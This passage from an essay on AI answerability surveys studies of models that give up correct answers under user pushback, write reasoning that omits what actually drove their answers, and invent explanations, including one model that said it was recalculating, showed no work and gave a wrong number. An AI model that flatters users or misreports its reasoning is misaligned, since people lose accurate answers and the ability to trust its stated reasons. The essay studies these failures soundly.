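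For accountability, the attitude is a kind of anger that includes a demand. Tollon describes his phone failing just as he was about to buy running shoes at a special price. His frustration made sense, but revenge on the phone would have been absurd. When we are angry at another person, we protest that she gave too little weight to our interests, and we call on her to see this. Tollon says current AI systems can't weigh interests in this way or take the perspective of the people they harm.

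Someone can be exempt from one kind of responsibility but not the others. Tollon follows Shoemaker in thinking that psychopaths are exempt from accountability because they can't appreciate what they have done to others, although people may still despise their character and ask for their reasons. AI systems are exempt from all three kinds of responsibility.

Tollon's article appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and its argument about answerability has aged worst. The insurer's agent can say that stains take weeks to form, which is more than a technical explanation of its output. Tollon would now have to argue that this reason had nothing to do with the refusal, or that the agent did not grasp it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's comparison with upbringing can be used against his point about values that come from designers. His argument about accountability is stronger, since a machine might describe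 the claimant's grief correctly without understanding her complaint about the letter.

Even if Tollon is right on all three counts, his conclusion covers only existing systems. He says that AI is the wrong kind of agent "at least for now", and that it is enough for his purposes that no system is conscious yet, leaving open whether one could be. So his argument supports treating today's agents as things to manage, but it doesn't support step 7 of the presupposition argument, the claim that no machine can ever be a responsible agent.

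### Whether blaming the machine excuses its makers

Others share Véliz's concern that blaming machines could let the people behind them escape responsibility. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that it is a tool built by others, often for corporate interests, and that those others can then more easily dodge responsibility. An article on AIhub similarly argues that people who mistake a system's functional independence for moral agency give others a way to deflect responsibility through language. For example, the insurer's spokesman might express regret that "the agent reached the wrong decision", as if the insurer had nothing to do with the agent.

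But a machine and the people behind it might both be answerable, just as two burglars who carry a piano out of a house are both answerable for the theft. Waltermann argues that the law can hold an AI agent and the people or companies behind it responsible together. She also denies that there is a "real" agency for the law to copy, but her reply doesn't depend on this. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility where others have seen a gap.

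The worry about what companies would do is harder to answer. A bad excuse can still work if it delays complaints or confuses a jury, and a company may lobby for rules that make the excuse legally valid. A rule based on the Roman fund could do this. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses thirty claims of £6,000 each, totalling £180,000. If the law limits the insurer's liability to the agent's fund of £50,000, the claimants lose the remaining £130,000. The law could instead make the fund an additional guarantee and leave the insurer liable for the rest, which would remove any reason to use the agent as an excuse.

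If an agent's owner has died, there may be nobody left to excuse. But if ownerless agents had to pay only from their own funds, some living owners would have an incentive to disown theirs. The rule would also have to hold liable anyone who had released an agent or was still secretly profiting from it. The charge is therefore a good reason to be careful about legal status, and a reason to distrust companies that blame their software.

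### Accepting the presupposition without excluding machines

Defenders of a relational account can accept much of the presupposition argument. They can agree that people who argue with each other treat each other as answerable, and that only a being that can understand reasons and answer for what it says is a responsible agent. They need not hold that a user makes a chatbot answerable by arguing with it, since one person's presupposition is not a practice and may be mistaken. But they reject the inference that what is true of today's machines is true of every machine people could ever have.

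Imagine two farming villages that share a river and have used an AI agent for thirty years to divide the water. It gives reasons for each decision, and any farmer can challenge them. When a farmer shows that it has misread the level of a reservoir, it withdraws the decision and checks its other decisions for the same mistake. It keeps its commitments when the villages replace the model it runs on. At an annual meeting, the farmers can overrule it or take away some of its powers. They complain about it, including to the agent itself. The company that built it remains liable for defects.

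A visitor tells the farmers that they are deceiving themselves, because dialogue presupposes a partner who understands reasons and answers for what he says. The farmers could agree with her about dialogue, since this presupposition concerns what a partner must be able to do, not what he must be made of. If she thinks the agent can't answer for anything because it has no feelings, she will need an argument like Véliz's. If she thinks it has no place in a community that holds it to its word, she can see at the annual meeting that it does.

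A functionalist would probably reach the same verdict about this agent, but the two accounts differ over an exact copy that a factory finished this morning. The functionalist would say the copy is as fit to answer as the original. On a strong relational account, the copy is not answerable yet, because it belongs to no practice in which anyone could ask it for its reasons. The functionalist seems right about the copy's abilities, and the relational account seems right about its obligations, since the copy has decided nothing and made no promises to the farmers or anyone else.

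The farmers could be wrong too. Suppose an engineer discovers that the agent has always allocated the water by lot and made up its reasons afterwards. By the standards of their own practice, the farmers should then stop treating it as answerable for its decisions, no matter how long they have done so or how well the arrangement has kept the peace. They could rule this out only with experiments like those engineers might run on the insurer's agent.

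## Tests of whether models give reasons and stand by them

Researchers have run many such experiments on language models, mostly with puzzles, quizzes and invented dilemmas, and seldom with an agent that has a job like handling claims. The experiments bear on four things the claimant could expect of a good surveyor. He could defend his report when she objected, and he would accept what followed from it. He could tell her the reasons he had actually relied on, and he would reach the same verdict if she described the same damage in different words.

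### Defending a position under challenge

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how well nine models could defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. Each model gave a verdict and its reasons. A language model acting as judge then identified the type of argument and asked questions suited to that type. For instance, if a model had argued that telling a patient the truth would do more good than harm, the judge might ask how likely the good effects were. Two judge models then scored the answers on whether their claims were reasonable to believe, relevant to the verdict, and sufficient to support it.

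The models almost never strayed from the point. The judges failed 18% of the defences on at least one criterion, but two models accounted for most of these failures. The failure rate was 1% for GPT-5.4, between 3% and 13% for six other models, 51% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of Llama's result comes from a formatting problem that the software mishandled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the two judges, but GPT-5.4, the other judge, failed Claude's defences for insufficient grounds about as often as Claude did.

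Only about 2% of the defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. The weak ones used more words like "might" and "perhaps", because the model had narrowed its claim under questioning without withdrawing it. Such hedging can make a claim more accurate, as when a surveyor who blamed a slow leak adds "probably" after seeing the fresh break, but it is evasive if he adds the word just to end the conversation. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot tell these cases apart. They think a better test would include someone affected by the decision, who could accept or reject the model's concession.

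*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by models with 150 by human experts and non-experts. Phrases that sound uncertain without specifying what is uncertain, or why, were about twice as common in the models' essays. Bakhshi connects this with Brandom's notion of entitlement. But only the models had instructions to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may explain some of the difference.

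A more familiar weakness is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4, by asking "Are you sure?" after they had answered. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. The 46% includes cases in which a model rightly corrected a mistake.

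Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied corrections and surrenders separately. They replayed short conversations to eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 760,000 times. Each conversation contained a question, an answer and one line of pushback from the user. A matching version left out the pushback, so they could measure how much that line increased the chance that the model would change its answer. For one set of questions, the model had to say whether the narrator of each of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, for four of the models.

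| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer without proposing another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

So a model that changes its answer when a user states an opposing opinion may keep it when a user merely questions it. Claude Opus 5 kept its answers in both cases. Models changed their answers far more often on stories where their repeated answers had been divided, but they sometimes changed unanimous answers too. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 trial answers, then called it wrong after a user expressed the opposite opinion without giving a reason.

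Huang and Zhang also set arithmetic problems in which a model had to track two counters through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% when it faced four of the six polite kinds of pushback. At least 84% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. When the user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, incorrect number.

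Other researchers disagree about whether an empty challenge ever helps. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that it can lead a model to correct itself if the model is allowed to reason at some length before answering again. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. These findings may be compatible, because a model can redo a sum, but thinking for longer may not help it correct the date of a battle.

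Huang and Zhang tested whether having a rationale makes a model stand firm. They inserted either a bare verdict on a moral story or the same verdict with a rationale the model had written. When the user disagreed, the rationale reduced changes of verdict by only about 3 percentage points on average. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument had much of the same effect. This is a reason to doubt that a model's firmness reflects the strength of its argument.

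Reasons made more difference in arithmetic. Pushback made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon a correct answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often if the answer stood alone, but only 4 to 6 points more often if a full derivation came with it. A derivation containing an error also made the model somewhat less likely to abandon the wrong answer it supported. But when the user disputed the answer, the model corrected a faulty derivation far more often than it gave up a sound one, in 57% of replies versus 6% for one kind of challenge and 38% versus 4% for another.

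In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations, with a simulated user pressing eight models over five messages. They favoured scenarios likely to cause trouble. On average, the models gave up a well-supported position without new evidence in 33% of the conversations, but they never failed to revise one when the evidence required it. A model that agreed with everything would also revise its position whenever the user had good evidence, so the second result offers limited reassurance.

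An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the figure from 33% to 5%, but it also made most of the models colder towards upset users. The models could evidently resist pressure before they received the instruction, but whether they did depended on someone else's instructions. The insurer writes its agent's instructions, so it can largely decide how hard it will be for the claimant to get the agent to change its answer.

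### Accepting what a claim implies

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested whether models writing proofs keep to what Brandom would call their commitments. Each model had to solve 300 logic problems in small steps that a program could check. Some steps were badly wrong. GPT-5.2 once inferred "A15" from "A16 or A15", which is like inferring that a leak is in the bathroom just because it is in either the kitchen or the bathroom.

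Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each proof that contained any, and asked the model that had written the proof whether the step's conclusion followed. The nine strongest models answered correctly every time, gave counterexamples, and rated the mistakes as easy to see. So they had written things that they rejected when someone asked about them separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and measure it with an index:

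ESI = 1 − log(1 + γ*s*) / log(1 + γ)

Here *s* is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its own separate judgments, and γ, which they set at 5, determines how heavily the index penalises a small share. The index is 1 if no proof conflicts with the model's judgments and 0 if every proof does. GPT-5.2 wrote 58 such proofs out of 300, so *s* is about 0.193, and the calculation is:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5 × 0.193) / log 6 = 1 − log 1.967 / log 6 ≈ 0.62

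| Model | Proofs with a step the model itself rejects | Share of 300 proofs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |

GPT-5.2's index of 0.62 means that 19% of its proofs conflict with its own judgments, not nearly 40% as Arkoudas and Batzoglou say, because the logarithm makes the index fall faster than the share rises. They also say that a model with an index below 0.5 will contradict itself in most of its proofs, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than a third. However, they asked only about steps that the checking program had found invalid, so their method would not reveal whether a model also rejects some of its own valid steps.

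Arkoudas and Batzoglou think human mathematicians, unlike the models, would not make such elementary errors, but they did not test any people. They estimate that GPT-5.2 made logical errors in fewer than 1% of its lines, which sounds like a rate a person could have. Most people who have checked their own homework have found a mistake that they recognised at once. Someone who drops a bad inference when another person points it out is doing part of what answerability requires. But the claimant has to find the bad inference first, and the refusal letter may not include it.

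### Giving the reasons that produced the answer

Many recent models write out a train of thought before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In one common test, they give a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, it very probably used the hint, and researchers can check whether its train of thought mentions the professor.

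Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like this in 2025 on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that the rate at which models of this kind mentioned using the hint was often below 20%. Results vary greatly between models and tests. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2026 study of twelve models with published weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three models that reason before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than models that do not, though the researchers used only one kind of hint.

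People also leave out what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the pair of stockings they thought was best from a row of four. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

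In a 2012 Swedish study, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to rate moral statements on a form, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the participants read their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. They were still answerable for their moral views, so knowing the true causes of every judgment can't be a condition of answerability. Therefore, the models' failures in the hint tests do not show, on their own, that models cannot answer for anything.

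Researchers can also test a train of thought by removing it, inserting a mistake, or replacing it with meaningless filler. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes these methods, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do well without it, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer. So if the insurer's agent has to add up thirty invoices, its written reasoning may well produce the total. If the claim looks easy, the agent may settle on a refusal first and write the reasons afterwards.

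*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit the claimant better. Researchers change the factors a model has called decisive and see whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. If the agent says the stains were decisive, engineers could submit the same claim with photographs of a clean floor. They could also change only the postcode, which should make no difference. This would catch an agent that gave one reason and acted on another, though it would not reveal every influence on the decision.

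Henselmans and colleagues compared what models wrote before reaching a moral verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used the same type of argument in only 58% to 80% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the earlier reasoning, perhaps because they are easier to present briefly. But a single judge model classified all the arguments, so some of the differences may come from inconsistent classification. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only a summary of the earlier reasoning.

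*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether models can report their own internal states. The researchers identified the pattern of activity for a concept such as bread, added it to a model during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed anything. The models answered correctly in some circumstances, but even the best, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in only about a fifth of trials. The study warns that apparent introspection in models is often an illusion.

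A variation on this experiment resembles Hall's trick page. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up an explanation. This suggests that the model was checking some record of its earlier states, and that tampering with the record could make it take responsibility for a word it hadn't chosen.

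According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a model's report of its own state counts as introspection only if it is correct and depends causally on that state. The model must not merely infer the state from its own earlier text, and the report must come from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of it into words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, carried a detectable signal that researchers had added a concept, although its most likely answer was still "no". Better prompts improved its reports. But detecting an artificially added concept, such as bread, is very different from noticing that a postcode influenced a refusal.

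### Judging the same case in different words

If the claimant asks "Should you refuse my claim?" and the agent says no, it should say yes when she asks "Should you pay my claim?" In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a representative sample of Americans. In moral dilemmas, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The human participants showed no such tendency. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting.

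Huang and Zhang measured the same tendency in newer models by asking about each story in two ways, whether the act was wrong and whether it was acceptable. They calculated a bias:

β = P(yes, when asked if it was wrong) + P(yes, when asked if it was acceptable) − 1

A consistent judge says yes to exactly one of the two questions, so β is zero. If a model says yes to the first question 40% of the time and to the second 50% of the time, β is −0.1, a bias of 10 percentage points towards "no". Without pushback, no model analysed had a bias larger than 6.6 points. This suggests that newer models are steadier than those Cheung tested, though the two studies used different cases. But when a user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted 26.4 points towards "no". Some apparent changes of moral view under pressure may therefore be a stronger preference for the word "yes"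 or "no", whichever question is asked.

People are inconsistent too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Later studies found similar effects even among professional philosophers. The fact that wording sometimes affects a model's judgments can't by itself disqualify it as a moral judge, because the same standard would disqualify human beings.

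Still, a participant who is shown that the two descriptions of the programme are equivalent will usually feel that she has to change one of her answers or explain the difference. These experiments mostly just measured the inconsistency. A more useful test of answerability would be to show a model its two conflicting verdicts and see whether it settles on one for a reason and then applies that reason to a new case.

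### From giving reasons to being bound by them

A functionalist could point to Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic. When challenged, the model recalculated and usually based its answer on the result. This is a limited kind of responsiveness to reasons, and it is hard to dismiss as telling users what they want to hear. But the same model had the highest failure rate at defending its moral verdicts and the largest shift towards "no" under pressure. We expect these abilities to come more or less together in a human adult, so a functionalist should hesitate to treat success at one as evidence of a general capacity to answer for what one says and does.

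A defender of the presupposition argument could cite these failures to support claim (c), that machines lack reason and answerability, but only for current models. Even among current models, Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts under pressure that changed Claude Sonnet 5's. People also make some of the same mistakes.

The defender's better argument is that a model may concede a point and owe nothing to anyone afterwards. A surveyor who concedes a point to the claimant still has to stand by it the next day. Huang and Zhang could replay the same conversation to a model as often as they liked, because nothing it conceded in one replay carried over to the next. This argument would apply even to a model with perfect scores.

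The functionalist may reply that the same would be true of a person in a psychology experiment. If she agrees in the laboratory that an imaginary insurer should pay £6,000, she does not then owe anyone the money. This is a fair reply, because an experiment usually removes the relationships in which people incur obligations, whether the subject is a person or a machine. But the person has a life outside the laboratory in which others already hold her to what she says, and the models in these experiments had no such life.

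If an insurance claims agent had a permanent record, engineers could test whether it kept to its concessions for a year. Success would be good evidence that the agent was reliable, and perhaps that it understood what it had conceded. Whether a concession bound the insurer would still depend on the policy and the law.

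## Experiments and surveys on how people blame machines

Whoever owes the claimant an answer under the policy and the law, she may still be angry with the agent itself. Psychologists usually study such reactions with short stories called vignettes. They change a detail between versions, such as whether a person or a machine made the decision, and compare participants' ratings. The results matter to relational accounts, but they depend on what participants are asked, because someone can think that a machine caused a harm, or ought to explain it, without wanting to punish it.

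### A guilty mind in a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 people in the United States one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and either many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants then rated Jarvis on seven-point scales.

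Participants' judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They thought polluting was wrong only when Jarvis did it knowingly, whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. When people fell ill, however, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when the rain came in time, though this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), with about 43 participants per version. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after serious harm people look for a human being who is really responsible, but they could not test this because they asked only about Jarvis.

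In law, knowing that one is doing harm is one form of guilty mind. Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee. To test whether they meant this literally, Stuart and Kneer then showed them four sentences together: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in inverted commas), that he had information, and that he was aware. If participants thought that robots know things only in a manner of speaking, they should have preferred the more cautious sentences for the robot, but they showed no such preference.

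However, half of them had just read that Jarvis knew. A child who says that the wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood* knew where the grandmother lived is following the story and has no particular view about real wolves. The experiment is better evidence that people who accept that a robot knew something judge its act much as they would a person's.

### The same act by a person and by an AI agent

More recent experiments describe systems closer to the insurer's agent. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which someone hacks bank accounts to steal money. Participants in Britain and the United States rated the human and the AI separately from 0 to 100. The table gives the average blame in two of the five experiments.

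| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

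Participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct. The gap was 20 points when each had decided to hack and 40 points when each had only obeyed. Ratings of who caused the loss followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado think people see an obedient AI as having little choice but believe a person could have refused. That seems right about obedience, but perceived autonomy can't explain all the results, because an AI that chose its own goal received no more blame than one that chose only the means.

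People sometimes blame a machine more than a human. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. They also cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human. Which one people blame more seems to depend on what they expect of a machine in the job.

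### Punishment that people doubt will work

In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,315 people in the United States about harm in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or alone. These are the average ratings on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

| Question | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
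|---|---|---|
| How responsible was the agent? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much punishment does it deserve? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware was it of what it did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

So participants wanted some punishment for machines even though they thought the machines were hardly aware of their actions. On a scale from −2 to 2, they also tended to deny that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which machines would need to pay compensation. This opposition is a difficulty for Leibo and colleagues' suggestion that AI agents hold their own funds.

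A wish to correct the machine doesn't seem to explain why these participants wanted it punished. On average they agreed that it could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55), but those who thought so wanted no more punishment than the others (a correlation of −0.02). People who believed that punishment would deter a machine did tend to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34).

Participants were also more divided than the averages suggest. Their answers about punishing machines, on a scale from 0 to 3, had a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 1.28, which is possible only if about 70% of the answers were at one end or the other. The same figures imply that between 32% and 43% of participants chose the lowest rating. Most people wanted at least some punishment, as Lima and colleagues say, but a large minority apparently wanted none, so the law has no single public attitude to accommodate or resist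 on this question.

Nobody knows whether punishing a machine would comfort anyone it had harmed. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) mentions deletion as a machine's counterpart to the death penalty, and suggests that punishing developers and users may not satisfy people the way punishing the AI would. The participants in this experiment doubted that punishing the AI would satisfy people either, but none of them had suffered the harm.

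### Asking a machine to justify itself

Only one of these studies asked directly about answerability. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used the records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts consult a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In one experiment, 200 people read about judges who followed the advice of either this program or another judge. In a second, 194 people read about cases that either the program or a judge had decided alone. Both groups rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, on a scale from −3 to 3.

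Participants agreed most with the statement that the agent should justify its advice or decision, whether the agent was a machine or a human. They expected slightly less justification from a machine than from a human when the agent only gave advice (a difference of 0.17), but there was no significant difference when it made the decision. They agreed least with statements that the agent should take the blame or pay compensation, again with no significant difference between machines and humans. They did, however, ascribe the skills, authority and duty to do the job more to humans than to machines.

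These participants separated a demand for reasons from blame, which fits Smith's view that someone can be answerable without being at fault. It is less clear that they thought the program itself owed anyone a justification. A customer who says a cash machine should give a receipt may mean only that the bank should install one that does. The bail researchers read the result as support for AI whose workings people can explain. It would have helped to ask participants whether the program or the court had failed the defendant if no justification came.

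### Whether the makers and users receive less blame

Véliz and others warn that blaming machines lets the people behind them escape responsibility. In the punishment experiment, Lima and colleagues also asked about other parties, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor. When a machine acted alone rather than under supervision, participants held it more responsible and its supervisor less responsible, but they also held the manufacturer and the remaining parties more responsible. Apparently they did not think that holding the machine more responsible meant holding everyone else less responsible.

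Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the bank story, who had either ignored safety test results or never run the tests. They report that ratings of the AI hardly changed, while ratings of the user fell, mainly when the AI had chosen to hack. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When these components had chosen to hack, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI. But these comparisons are between experiments whose participants differed in average age by about eight years, so the changes in the story may not explain the whole difference.

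In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's files. Each participant judged two of four cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, in percentages that had to add up to 100. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Three participants who had started from the same percentages responded very differently.

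| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, by all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| New division, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| New division, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| New division, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the other three shares in proportion, so the company's share became 40/85, or 47%. The third reduced the company's share and raised the other two. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share, this change would reduce the victim's compensation by $15,000.

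Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the divisions of fault that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. In 71 of these, the share given to the victim, the user or both rose by more than a small margin when participants divided fault again without the AI on the list. That count includes people who, like the second participant, only rescaled the numbers. A better measure of the problem is that fault moved away from the company beyond such rescaling in 26 of 95 cases. Some of these changes may still be accidental, because people who divide fault twice seldom give the same percentages, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

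Nguyen and colleagues suggest making each company or user that handled the AI carelessly liable for all the compensation the victim is owed. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim, because the court would still reduce the compensation by the victim's share of the blame.

These experiments give Véliz's warning some support, but they do not show that people who blame a machine generally excuse its makers. The insurer has more to gain from a form that lists the agent among the parties at fault than from the claimant's anger at the agent.

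### Surveys about accountability and legal rights

Most of these participants came from websites that recruit people for paid studies. Nguyen's and Carro's teams used one called Prolific. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, although the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. An experiment can still show that changing the story changes the ratings, but its percentages may be wrong for the country as a whole.

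In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024, along with 582 AI researchers. They asked respondents to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups agreed that such a system should be accountable for its actions. Civil and political rights, such as voting, were among the things they were least willing to grant it. The median estimate of the chance that any such system already existed was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers, so the survey doesn't show whether people hold present chatbots accountable.

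Another answer bears on Véliz's dispute with Semler about whether a moral agent must be able to feel. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge, while most AI researchers did not. This suggests that Semler's view, that a moral agent need not feel, may seem less strange to AI researchers than to the public.

Verasight's September 2025 poll, *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, surveyed 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, so its results do not represent the public. Of these respondents, 38% thought that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights "such as protections and obligations", and 34% thought that no AI should have any. Another 8% favoured eventual rights similar to those of humans, and 20% were unsure. The first option combines protecting an AI with making it answerable,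 and many people might want one without the other.

### Whether people can help it

People do not seem to blame AI systems automatically. This counts against a claim that a defender of the presupposition argument might make, that people cannot help treating whatever they talk to as answerable, at least where blame is concerned. Of the 190 mock jurors whose answers Nguyen and colleagues used for this question, 121 assigned the AI no fault in either of their cases. People can apparently also find fault with a machine's conduct without taking it for a person, since the jurors who blamed the AI were hardly more inclined than the others to think that the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). One of them gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first".

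But reading about a machine is different from arguing with one. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews existing research instead of reporting a new experiment. It cites evidence that people respond socially to computers without noticing, for instance by being polite. In one study, people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake to robots that blamed a person or the team. In another, male participants preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. Stedtler and Leventi argue that reactive attitudes such as resentment often follow stereotypes and differences in power instead of wrongdoing, and that habits people form with machines may affect how they treat women.

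Even if politeness is automatic, it is not a demand for reasons. A driver may thank her satnav without expecting it to defend the route. A better test would let people dispute a refused claim with a working agent, after telling half of them that it chose its verdicts at random and wrote the reasons afterwards. If that half still pressed the agent for its reasons and resented bad ones, the view that people cannot help treating a conversation partner as answerable would look much stronger. If they stopped, it would show that people do this only while they think the partner has reasons to give.

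Neither result would show that the agent deserved the resentment. The billion viewers who blamed Champagne's tourist were wrong about him, and Stuart and Kneer accept that people blaming machines does not settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. They add that widespread blame would eventually matter morally and legally, since blame is a social phenomenon. But someone who thinks that a general practice of blaming machines could make them responsible would first have to show that the practice exists, and most of the mock jurors did not blame the AI at all.

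## What happened when deployed systems did harm

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether Air Canada owed a customer money because of what the airline's chatbot had told him.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the difference between the two fares, 880 Canadian dollars.

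The airline had already given Moffatt some explanation, but no refund. As Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also supplied a link to the correct policy. The representative added that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it, and had no reason to ask the chatbot anything.

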